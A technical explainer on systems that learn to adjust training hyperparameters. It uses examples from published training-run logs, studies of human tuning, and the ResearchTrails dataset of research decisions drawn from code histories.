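# Learning to tune neural network training from researchers' choices and from meta-training

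## Training settings and the ways a system can learn to change them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer fits to data. A training run is one execution of this fitting procedure, from the starting weights to the final model. The procedure also has settings that it does not learn, called hyperparameters, such as how far to move the weights at each step and how many examples to use per step. Researchers mostly choose hyperparameters from experience, published recipes and small trial runs, and they sometimes change them partway through long or expensive runs. For about a decade, researchers have also been building systems that learn to make these choices. Some copy recorded decisions, and others improve by practising on many small runs. More recently, researchers have shown a run's log to a general language model and asked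 it what to do next.

### The training loop

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network currently is. That number is the loss. For a language model it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The basic update moves every weight a short way against its gradient:

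new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A network with a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)² has its lowest loss at w = 3. If training starts at w = 5, the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. A learning rate of 0.01 would need about eleven steps to get as far. A learning rate of 0.5 reaches exactly 3 in one step. At 1.0, the weight moves to 1, where the loss is 4 again, and it then alternates between 5 and 1 forever. At 1.1, the weight moves to 0.6, the loss rises to 5.76, and it keeps rising with every later step.

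*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) shows that the same pattern holds more generally. It derives the best step size from the slope and curvature of the loss, and shows that a step more than twice that size can raise the loss. (In the example, the best is 0.5 and the limit is 1.0.) Computing the curvature of a real network takes a lot of computation, so people try several values instead. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, describes a test of four learning rates on a model with a billion weights. The run at 0.05 diverged almost at once, the run at 0.0001 was slow, and the runs at 0.0005 and 0.005 did about equally well. A tenfold range of acceptable values makes tuning by hand easier, but it also makes it harder for a learned tuner to show much of an advantage, unless the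 starting point was bad.

Most large runs use a more complex update than the one above. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the usual choice is AdamW. It keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to give each weight its own step size. The learning rate still scales the whole update.

### Why batch size matters

Computing the gradient over all the data before every update would take far too long. Each step instead uses a batch, a random sample of B examples, and averages their gradients. For a single weight, write the gradient from example i as G + zᵢ, where G is the gradient over all the data and zᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The batch average is then

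G + (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_B) / B

Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum in brackets has variance Bσ². Dividing the sum by B divides its variance by B², which leaves σ²/B. Suppose the true gradient is 4 and the noise from one example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, or a variance of 64. The gradient from a single example then has the wrong sign nearly a third of the time. A batch of 64 reduces the variance to 1, and the average almost never has the wrong sign.

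The result assumes that the examples in a batch are drawn independently. McCandlish and colleagues note that the factor becomes 1/B − 1/D when the batch is drawn without repeats from a dataset of D examples, but the 1/D term hardly matters when D is huge. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) checked the rule by measuring the noise along one direction in the space of weights. Doubling the batch cut the variance by a factor of about 2.3, close enough to the theoretical 2 for a rule of thumb.

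The best learning rate depends on batch size, because larger batches give less noisy gradients and less noise permits a larger step. In the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, the best learning rate is the one that would be best without noise, divided by 1 + N/B, where B is the batch size and N is the "noise scale", roughly the batch size at which noise and signal balance. Doubling the batch therefore nearly doubles the best learning rate when B is well below N, but barely changes it when B is well above N. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) finds that the largest stable learning rate depends on batch size in a similar way in a model simple enough to solve exactly. For AdamW, however, Hugging Face suggests raising the learning rate only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large would call for twice the learning rate.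 The noise scale also grows as the loss falls, so a batch size and learning rate that work well together at the start of a run may work poorly near the end.

### Schedules, checkpoints and validation loss

A schedule is a rule, fixed before the run, that gives the learning rate at each step. Most schedules begin with a warmup, a gradual rise from near zero, because an untrained network's gradients are erratic. Most also end with a decay, which Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32e*, explains with a V-shaped loss curve. The slope of such a curve never flattens near the bottom, so steps of constant length jump back and forth across the minimum until the decay shortens them. The long-standing default was a cosine curve from peak to end, which requires knowing the length of the run in advance. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) gives that inflexibility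 as the reason for a newer pattern, warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives the full settings for a Japanese language model with 8.6 billion weights. The learning rate rose over 2,000 steps to 0.0003 and stayed there. Batches held 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens for the first 3 million updates and 2,048 sequences for the next 500,000. In trials, smaller batches had given better results per token, but batches of 256 sequences did not keep the processors busy, so the team chose 512. To produce a finished model, the team started a separate run from a checkpoint and lowered its learning rate to zero, so that the main run could continue unchanged.

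A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run. It has to include the weights, the optimiser's state and the position in the schedule. Thomas points out that without the position, a resumed run would start its warmup again from nearly zero. A rollback returns the run to an earlier checkpoint and discards the steps made since.

Researchers judge progress partly by validation loss, the loss on data kept out of training, because a network can lower its training loss by memorising. But it can mislead when runs are compared partway through training. When Hugging Face compared a cosine schedule with warmup-stable-decay, the cosine run was ahead until the warmup-stable-decay run began its decay, and then the gap closed.

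### Tuning as a series of decisions

A person supervising a run looks at its state (recent losses, the size of the gradients, the current settings), takes an action, and sees a result some time later. The action may be to do nothing, or it may be an intervention, which is a change to a run in progress, such as a new learning rate or a rollback. *Towards White-box Benchmarks for Algorithm Control* (Biedenkapp, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2019) models this as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model for decisions in sequence. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a numerical reward. A policy is a function from states to actions. A fixed learning rate is a policy that returns the same action in every state, and a schedule is a policy that depends only on the step number. From here on, a controller means a system that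 observes the run and chooses interventions while an ordinary optimiser keeps updating the weights.

The reward is the awkward part of this framework. In the formula Biedenkapp and colleagues use, a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value, with γ usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a gain 500 decisions later counts for less than one per cent of a gain now. Whoever builds the system therefore chooses the horizon, the number of steps over which the effect of a decision counts.

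Choosing what to reward is a separate difficulty. A researcher wants a useful model, but the system is given a number to optimise. That number is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the researcher wants. Training loss is a proxy, and validation loss is usually a better one. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the loss curve looked fine, but after about a trillion tokens benchmark tests showed the model doing worse than an older one of little more than half its size at the same stage. A controller that used only the loss would not have detected the problem. The cause was a bug that gave parts of the network on different processors the same random starting values, and the team restarted the run.

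### Between runs, during a run, or in place of the update rule

Most tuning happens between runs. Someone picks settings, trains, looks at the final result and picks again. In *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022) call this static configuration, and they call varying settings while the algorithm runs dynamic configuration. Engineers do adjust settings by hand during the largest language-model runs, although Adriaensen and colleagues write that people do dynamic configuration only indirectly, by designing schedules and similar mechanisms.

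A search method that works between runs could in principle also find a good sequence of changes by treating the setting at each moment as a separate hyperparameter. But the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length that three options at each of 20 moments give about 3.5 billion, and testing each one takes a whole training run. On small artificial problems, Biedenkapp and colleagues found that this approach was adequate for short sequences but infeasible for long ones, where a system that could observe the state and learn by trial and error did better.

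A system can also replace the update rule with a learned optimiser, an update rule whose own parameters are trained. It takes in gradients and other statistics and outputs the change to each weight. (In some writing on AI safety, the term instead means a trained network that pursues its own goals.) Biedenkapp and colleagues suggest that controlling the hyperparameters of an existing optimiser may need much less data and transfer better to new problems, because the controller builds on decades of human design. That is plausible, but a controller of the learning rate can only produce updates that the underlying optimiser could already produce.

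### What each approach takes from one log entry

Suppose a log records that at step 40,000 the loss rose from 2.1 to 2.6, and that the researcher halved the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00015.

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the choices in recorded demonstrations. It treats the entry as an example whose input is whatever the researcher could see at step 40,000 and whose answer is "halve". If the system gave halving a probability of 0.2, a common scoring rule would assign a penalty of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training adjusts the system to raise that probability, and at 0.8 the penalty is down to about 0.2. The penalty doesn't depend on the loss at step 41,000, so the system learns to repeat the researcher's choice even if it was a mistake.

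A system that learns from researchers' choices trains on pairs of situation and decision. These need to include the many moments when the researcher looked at the training curves and changed nothing, because a system trained only on interventions would learn to always intervene. The system is trained to match the researcher's decisions, which is a proxy for tuning well and is only as good as those decisions.

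The choice of demonstrator matters because an algorithm can label as many situations as needed, including unfamiliar ones that the trained network gets into, while labels from a human expert are expensive. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) trained a network to copy the decisions of a slow algorithm, though on a different kind of search problem. Other systems learn from the recorded work of AI agents. No published system appears to directly copy the numerical changes that people make during a run, so "imitating researchers" usually means something slightly different from that.

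Meta-training trains an optimiser or controller on the results it produces over many training runs, so it requires knowing whether halving the rate led to a better final model. The log entry does not show this, because it records only the path the researcher took. One way to find out is to return to the checkpoint before step 40,000 and run two copies to the end, one with the halved rate and one without. If the halved copy finishes with a validation loss of 1.84 and the other with 1.81, halving was the worse choice, even if it steadied the loss curve at the time. One such comparison could easily be chance, so the method needs a great many runs, preferably on varied tasks. Adriaensen and colleagues' definition requires a method to carry experience from one run to another, which excludes methods that adapt within a single run and retain nothing afterwards. Meta-training therefore has two nested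 loops, an inner one that trains a network and an outer one that trains the system controlling it.

In *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021) built a controller that adjusts settings while simulated robots are being trained. At intervals it received the current losses, test performance and settings. One of its actions was to multiply, divide or leave unchanged the share of real (as opposed to simulated) experience in each batch. A single reward at the end of a run would have been too sparse to learn from, so they scored the robot's performance at intervals and compared it with what the original settings had achieved from the same amount of data. The controlled runs beat the original settings on all six tasks, including in runs two to three times longer than those the controller had trained on. The reward is still only a proxy for final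 performance, because a total of interim scores favours runs that do well early.

A prompted language model's weights do not change when it reads the log entry. It needs no tuning records beyond the log in its prompt, and relies on whatever its general training text contained about learning rates and unstable losses. The prompt also states its objective. In *Interactive Training*, Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the loss and learning-rate history of a small run, told it to minimise the final validation loss, and asked it to answer "Double", "Half" or "Same" with a short explanation. If the loss jumped from 2.1 to 2.6, such a model would probably answer "Half", since that is the textbook response.

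Zhang and colleagues tested the model on a run that they deliberately started at 500 times the learning rate of an ordinary run. The model lowered the rate and rescued the training. They compared this with a run that kept the bad rate throughout, so the result shows that the model could recognise a gross error. A simple rule that halves the rate whenever the loss stops falling might have done as well. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models may have been trained on too few demonstrations of mid-run intervention to do it reliably. Their software logs every intervention by a person or a model, and an imitation learner would need such records.

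## What researchers change during large training runs

Few laboratories publish what their engineers did while a large model was training. The best-known early exception is Meta, which built OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the team's notes, including a logbook of day-to-day training. Some newer reports also count the interventions in a run, so we can examine what a system that imitates researchers would have to copy and how much of it is in the logs.

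### Restarts, lower learning rates and skipped data

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe in *OPT* how they changed the learning rate while training OPT-175B. They had planned an ordinary schedule, in which the rate would rise for 2,000 steps and then fall linearly to a tenth of its peak. When the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed with a lower learning rate, which usually let the run recover.

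They also had to choose which checkpoint to restart from. The run stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, a format in which very small gradients round to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor that it adjusted during training. They noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero and the outputs of the network's last layer tended to grow sharply. They therefore looked for checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs shrank again. An imitator that received only the loss curve and the learning rate could not learn to make this choice, because it depended on the scaling factor and the size of the last layer's outputs.

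Early in the run, the team also lowered the threshold for gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than that threshold, from 1.0 to 0.3, and this helped. They tried replacing AdamW with the basic update rule, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. They kept the batch size at 2 million tokens throughout.

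Hardware failures caused far more interruptions. Over two months they led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. According to *OPT 175B*, a web page about the run, the job was running between 52% and 59% of the time. In a log, a restart after a processor failure can look much like a restart after a diverging loss, but only the second kind is useful for learning about tuning.

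Google's PaLM, another large language model from 2022, had similar trouble. Its loss spiked about twenty times despite gradient clipping, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a study of much smaller language models that reviews these older logs. The loss recovered only when the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some batches of data. A controller that could only change the learning rate could not have copied them, because it could not choose which examples the network saw next.

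Batch size changes during some large runs, but mostly by plan. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 65-billion-weight OLMo model from the research institute AI2, whose schedule repeatedly doubled the batch from about 2 million tokens to about 16 million. Researchers use judgement in setting such a schedule, but they do so before the run, not in response to anything that happens in it.

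Sometimes no change of settings is enough to stabilise a run. In 2025 Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, trained a 32-billion-weight model whose loss kept spiking. At first the team let the spikes pass, because the loss recovered quickly and the model was well ahead of their earlier ones. They tightened gradient clipping, skipped steps with unusual losses or gradients, and limited the size of the weight updates, all with little effect. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that they also rebuilt the optimiser's saved state. After a later spike, the loss settled at a higher level than before, and skipping the step that caused it did not solve the problem. A different optimiser, Muon, looked promising at first, but the loss soon shifted in a similar way.

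The team finally changed the network itself by adding QK norm, a rescaling step inside the attention layers. They kept the existing weights and optimiser state and warmed the learning rate up again. The loss caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens, or only about 200 steps at that run's batch size, and settled slightly lower than before. An imitator limited to hyperparameters could not have copied this change, although it could have copied every failed attempt in this episode.

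### Which spikes lead to a rollback

Two reports from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describe more recent practice. *K2-V2* (2025) covers a model with 70 billion weights, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion. Both count loss spikes with the same formula:

z = (current loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median deviation)

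The recent median covers a trailing window of 1% of the run. The median deviation is the typical distance between the loss and that median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 gives a standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A z-score above 5 counts as a spike. In one spike from the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times the usual fluctuation. The usual fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, so any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

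The z-score is for counting spikes after the run. During the run, a separate monitor triggers restarts, but only for wide spikes. It restarts the run if every loss in a window of recent steps is above one threshold and at least one is above a second, higher threshold. The K2-V2 team ignored narrow spikes because they often correct themselves and every restart throws away computation. Wide spikes had sometimes harmed the model's performance on later tests.

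For the largest K2-Horizon model, a monitor checked the loss every half hour and restarted training if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. It restarted from the last checkpoint before the high losses, and checkpoints were about 250 steps apart. *K2-Horizon* notes that these thresholds need retuning when the range of losses shifts. In the second phase of training, which used a different mix of data, the loss was still about 1.01 after 50,000 steps, so ordinary training would have met the first condition all the time. A network that learned restart decisions from raw loss values would have the same weakness, and z-scores would probably be a better input.

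A model trained to imitate a log full of the monitor's automatic restarts would mostly learn a rule that an engineer has already written in a few lines of code, so it would learn little about how people make these decisions. Engineers use their own judgement when the rule fails, and *K2-Horizon* describes one such case in detail.

Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of ten resumes from there, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The team had deliberately set no limit on restarts. They treat repeated failure at one step as a signal that an engineer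 should look at the checkpoint and decide how far to roll back.

### The spikes that disappear from the record

A rollback splits a run's history into the segments that led to the final model and the branches that the team discarded. *K2-Horizon* counts spikes in both. In the table, a rollback means going back by more than 250 steps, which excludes routine restarts from the latest checkpoint. The 375-billion-weight flagship has a row for each of its two phases.

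| Run | Steps | Spikes in the surviving history | Spikes on discarded branches | Share discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 11 |

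The 69% for phase 1 needs careful interpretation. If the run replayed the same steps and spiked again, each replay counted separately, so the 184 are not independent, and a few stretches that spiked repeatedly, like the one near step 200,000, may account for many of them. The shares also vary widely, and for the 3.7B model the surviving history is nearly complete.

For the flagship, though, omitting the discarded branches would badly mislead an imitator. In one phase 1 episode, the loss began to climb at step 84,114, reached 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run went back to about step 82,000, and the surviving history passes through the same steps without a spike. That history contains only the spikes that nobody rolled back. Phase 1 has 83 of them, nearly all followed by a decision to carry on, so an imitator trained only on the surviving history would learn that spikes never call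 for a rollback. More data of the same kind would not correct this. The training set has to include the discarded branches, with a record of where each one ended and where the run resumed.

Published loss curves often omit these branches because the curves are meant to show how the final model was trained. The K2-V2 report leaves them out of its loss curve, although the team analysed them separately and the K2-Horizon team released its training logs.

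The timing of spikes also differs between runs. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs that held the learning rate constant, between 43% and 67% did, and the lower end of that range is close to an even spread. In the 0.9B model, whose learning rate followed a cosine decay, 91% did. The team suspects that a constant high rate keeps producing spikes late in a run. K2-V2 also used a cosine schedule, which fits this explanation, but the runs differed in other ways and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, an imitator trained on older cosine runs would have few examples of late interventions to draw on when a constant-rate run became unstable near the end.

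Acting before a spike would be better than acting after it, so the K2-Horizon team tested whether the gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient, helps predict spikes. They modelled the chance that a spike starts at each step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. Readings from the previous ten steps clearly helped predict a spike, but readings from 11 to 100 steps before added nothing measurable. When the gradient norm in those last ten steps was one standard deviation above normal (on a log scale), the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. The team thinks this late rise may simply be the start of the spike.

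This signal is weak even as a warning. Phase 1 had 267 spikes in at least 210,000 steps, or at most about one in 800 steps. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises that to about one in 400, so a controller that intervened on this signal would nearly always be wrong. Other measurements may be more useful. Marin found that unusually large weight updates always came before its loss spikes, although limiting those updates did not fix the problem.

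### How well people tune, and why they do it by hand

Copying researchers is only worthwhile if they are good at tuning. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 31 people, who each had up to two hours to tune the same small image classifier. The participants could set 15 hyperparameters, 11 of which had default values. They could watch the loss during each run and cancel it early, and they saw the accuracy on validation images after each completed run. The experimenters hid the names of the network and the dataset so that nobody could look up a good recipe. They then trained the network ten times with each person's final settings and measured its accuracy on separate test images.

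People with more months of deep learning experience tended to get higher final accuracy (rank correlation 0.60) and needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. Most of the experienced participants started from the default values and built on them, while novices began changing the optional settings straight away. Everyone who started from the defaults ended above 50% accuracy, and the average across all participants was 56%.

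The study has clear limits, several of which Anand and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one task and one network, and it counts anyone with more than nine months of experience as an expert. People who had trained networks for longer may also have differed in other ways, such as general programming skill. The researchers report significant differences between the experience groups, but their test compares how widely results vary within each group, not the group averages.

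The results do not establish that people beat random search either. A sample of 320 random settings averaged 42%, but each participant tried about 15 settings and submitted the best one. The fair comparison is the best of 15 random settings, which would be well above the random average. The study also does not measure the skill that the OPT or K2 engineers were using, because participants tuned between runs and could do nothing during a run except cancel it.

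The study's most useful finding for imitation is probably that participants differ in how well they tune. Even among the experts, accuracy varied by as much as 5 percentage points. Novices said they made most of their choices by guessing, so a system that learned equally from all 31 participants would learn partly from guesswork.

The researchers also tried to record participants' reasons by offering a short list of comments, such as "It is just a guess", to attach to each value. Novices attributed 22% of their values to past experience with deep learning, which they did not have, apparently confusing it with what they had learned from earlier attempts in the same session. So even when a log includes reasons, they may not be reliable.

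Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Machine Learning Practitioners Still Use Manual Tuning?*, interviewed ten practitioners with about five years' experience on average. The practitioners already had access to automatic methods, including Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. The interviewers knew of no hard evidence that manual tuning beats such methods, and they cite several cases in which it performed worse.

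The practitioners had other reasons for tuning by hand. Some wanted to understand their model, and changing one setting at a time let them test a guess immediately. Some were working on new designs and expected bugs, which they thought they would spot faster when tuning by hand. Others had too little computing power for a broad search, or wanted to avoid the work of setting one up. One scientist thought that anyone who admitted to spending two weeks on automatic tuning would "get looked at a bit strange". Another tuned by hand to avoid arguments with colleagues over shared machines.

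A sample of ten volunteers from 80 people contacted cannot show how common each motive is. But the motives matter for training an imitator, because logs usually contain only the values people tried, not their reasons. A researcher may sensibly try a very high learning rate to see whether a new design breaks, even if the resulting run is terrible. An imitator would learn to use that learning rate even when the goal is a good model. Hasebrook and colleagues also found that people could not fully explain their own choices afterwards.

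### One log entry as a training example

The K2-Horizon rollback to step 196,000 shows how an entry like this becomes training data. The input would include the learning rate of 0.00014, the list of available checkpoints, and the loss, which had been near 0.9 before it shot up around step 199,540. The answer would be "resume from step 196,000". With checkpoints every 250 steps, there were about 15 possible answers from that step to 199,500, not counting any change to the settings. Resuming from 196,000 instead of 199,500 gave up another 3,500 steps of training, or about 117 billion tokens.

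The input must also include the history of failed attempts. Without it, the ten earlier restarts from step 199,500 would look almost identical to this case, even though the decision was different. A model trained to imitate all eleven decisions would give the latest checkpoint a probability of about 0.91 and the rollback to an earlier checkpoint about 0.09. If it always chose the more likely option, it would restart from step 199,500 indefinitely, as the monitor did. The log should also record who made each decision, because most of those ten restarts were presumably automatic.

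*K2-Horizon* does not explain why the engineers went back to step 196,000 rather than, for example, step 198,000. The OPT team at least named the two measurements that guided their choice of checkpoint. Sometimes the reason for a change comes from outside the run. *BLOOM* (2022), a report on an open model with 176 billion weights, says the team decided to train for 25 billion more tokens because other researchers published new findings during the run on the best balance of model size and data. A model trained to imitate the engineers could not have predicted that decision from information about the loss.

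The entry also leaves out options that the engineers considered and rejected, such as lowering the learning rate or skipping data the way the PaLM team did. Marin's account is unusual in listing the failed fixes, but the team wrote it after they knew what had worked. Software that logs interventions as people make them and a project's code history could both help, but neither records options that people considered but never tried.

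The entry also doesn't show what would have happened without the rollback. The repeated attempts give only a partial answer. Of the six that reached the difficult steps, one got past them without a deeper rollback, so luck evidently played some part, and the rollback's success is weaker evidence that it helped than it first appears. Most interventions lack even this much evidence, because running a second copy of a large model to check a decision costs too much.

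*K2-V2* contains a rare exception. The team had planned to lower the learning rate to zero, but near the end of the run they saw that the overall size of the weights had stopped changing once the rate fell below 1% of its peak. They decided to hold the rate at 1% instead and compared the two options over the last 20,000 steps. The size of the weights kept falling with the constant rate and levelled off with the original schedule. That supports their account, but it does not show which option gave the better model. They were also preparing for further training stages, so the lowest loss at the end of this stage was not their only aim.

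Such comparisons would take much less compute on small models, which can also become unstable. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* cites a measurement in which a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights diverged within the first 5% of training in about one run in ten. A researcher could save a checkpoint before each divergence and try several responses from it, including doing nothing. This would show the outcomes of alternative responses, which logs of large runs lack, though the best response for a small model might not be the best for one three thousand times its size.

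## ResearchTrails: imitating researchers' decisions from code histories

Logs of large training runs are scarce, but thousands of research projects publish their code with its change history. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, used such histories to build ResearchTrails, a dataset of 13,271 decisions from 599 machine learning projects. They then trained a language model to predict what the researchers did next. Some of the decisions concern learning rates and batch sizes, so the model learns to imitate human choices about training, but it learns only the kind of change people made, not the values they picked.

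### From commits to decisions

Most researchers keep their code in Git, a program that saves each set of changes as a "commit" with a date and a short message. One commit is often too small to count as a research decision. In an example from Gong and colleagues, one commit changes a component of the network, the next updates the script that starts training, and a third plots the results. Together they make up a single decision to study a new version of that component.

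The team started from about 15,200 papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, from 2022 to 2025. About 5,000 of them linked to a code repository whose front page gave the paper's title. The team kept only projects with at least five commits before the preprint came out, at least 30 days between the first commit and the preprint, and at least two commit messages containing research-related words. That left 677 projects. For many of the others, the researchers had probably uploaded their code all at once after finishing the work.

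GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, then read each project's commits in order while keeping a running list of decisions. It classified each commit as irrelevant to the research, an addition to a decision already on the list, or the start of a new one. It marked 57% as irrelevant. It had to quote the code behind every decision, and a program checked that the quotations matched the stored code exactly. The team dropped projects with fewer than five decisions, which left 599, about 4% of the original papers.

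The model also put each decision into one of three categories:

| Category | Decisions | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 5,226 | 39% | Building or revising what the paper proposes |
| Experiment | 6,826 | 51% | Changing how the researchers test it, including the settings of rival methods |
| Ablation | 1,219 | 9% | Changing a hyperparameter of the proposed method, or comparing versions of its parts |

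An ablation usually means removing part of a system to see what difference it makes. The category here is wider and includes most changes to the learning rate, batch size, optimiser or schedule of the researchers' own model. Its total of 1,219 is not a count of numerical tuning decisions, because some ablations compare designs and involve no numbers, and the initial settings of a new component count as part of the method instead. A sweep over one hyperparameter counts as a single decision, however many values the researchers tried.

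One project in the dataset developed a way to speed up image and text models by merging similar tokens. In April 2024 its researchers replaced a formula for the width of a bell-shaped weighting with a fixed value of 0.5, and later went back to the formula. In May they compared the formula with nine fixed widths between 0.1 and 2.0. ResearchTrails records that comparison as one entry, which gives the range but not how well any of the nine widths worked.

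The whole dataset has this gap because Gong and colleagues kept the contents of training logs and notebook outputs out of the material that GPT-5.6 Sol read. The entries therefore show what people changed but not the results they were reacting to. A learning rate typed on the command line leaves no commit. The dataset also contains only projects that ended in a paper at a leading conference, so it is biased toward successful work, as a training log would be without its discarded branches.

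### Predicting the next decision

The training began with behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which fits a model to the recorded choices one at a time. Here the input for each choice is a list of the project's earlier decisions, and the loss for one project is

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | p, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where p is the instruction, aₜ is the text of decision number t, and π is the probability the model gives to that text. The formula gives every decision the same weight, including the 12% that the researchers later abandoned and the 12% that they replaced. In the token-merging project, one recorded decision was to add the sum and the mean of a set of scores together. This multiplied all the scores by the same amount and left their ranking unchanged, but an imitator would learn it like any other decision.

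Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 375 examples from 125 projects. Each example had one, two or three earlier decisions as input. The training therefore covered only the second, third and fourth decisions of a project. Researchers are mostly still setting up their method and data at that stage, and much of the tuning probably comes later.

A second language model scored each prediction against what the researchers actually did. It gave up to 2 points for changing the same part of the project and up to 2 points for making the same kind of change, for a maximum of 4. The untrained model averaged 1.03. Behavioural cloning raised the average to 1.20 after three passes through the data, and further passes did not help.

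Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on test projects kept falling. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means that the model gave more probability to the exact words of the recorded decision. A model can lower its perplexity by learning how the entries are usually phrased, without getting better at predicting what the researchers would do. That may have happened here, since GPT-5.6 Sol had written all the entries and presumably had a recognisable style.

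The next stage used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to get a higher reward. For each list of earlier decisions, the model wrote eight predictions. Each prediction's reward was the judge's score, or zero if the format was wrong. If the eight rewards were 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, their mean would be 1.5. Training would then make the first prediction more likely, in proportion to the 2.5 points by which its reward exceeded the mean, and the last two less likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the cloned version. After ten passes, the average score reached 1.51.

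The judge also supplied the rewards, so the model might have learned only that judge's quirks. To check, Gong and colleagues had another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, score the same predictions. Opus 5's average score rose from 1.33 after cloning to 1.64 at the end, so most of the improvement seems to be real, as measured by the scoring rules. Opus 5's average was slightly higher after seven passes, at 1.67, while the original judge's average barely changed between the seventh and tenth passes.

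To help interpret the trained model's score of 1.51, the team also had Opus 5 write near misses, which were deliberately close to the real decision but acted on a different part of the project in a different way. The judge gave these an average of 2.39 and gave unrelated decisions 0.10. On average, the model's predictions therefore matched the real decision much better than unrelated decisions did, but less closely than the near misses.

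### Retrieved examples and written skills

A language model can also use past projects without further training if they are in its prompt. Gong and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 134 projects, using material from 19 others. Some prompts contained whole projects as examples, and others contained "skills", a document of general rules that Opus 5 had written after reading the material. The table shows the average score out of 4.

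| Added to the prompt | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Two random projects | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| All 19 projects | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| The two most relevant projects | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Skills from the final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Skills from histories in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
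| Skills from histories in true order | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

Relevant examples helped a little, and random ones hurt slightly. The skills from the true histories did best in every column, with a mean 0.29 above the baseline. They beat the skills from shuffled histories, which suggests that the order of decisions is useful information. The three runs behind each figure probably reflect variation in Gemini's predictions but not in the quality of the documents Opus 5 wrote, so the gaps between the three kinds of skills are less certain than they look.

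Gong and colleagues take these results as evidence that learning from the histories improves scientific exploration. The skills document suggests a narrower conclusion, because it consists of rules for guessing what researchers usually do next. For example, if a project has data but no way of measuring results, the model should predict that the researchers will define a measure. If no rule fits, it should predict another small change to whatever they changed last. The document also instructs the model not to commit to specific numerical values, such as learning rates or thresholds.

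The skills may improve advice as well as prediction, but the evidence is only two example conversations. In these, GPT-5.6 Sol with the skills suggested smaller tests to find the faulty component. Without them, it proposed a remedy straight away. Testing first sounds like better advice, but nobody ran the suggested experiments.

### What counts as the same decision

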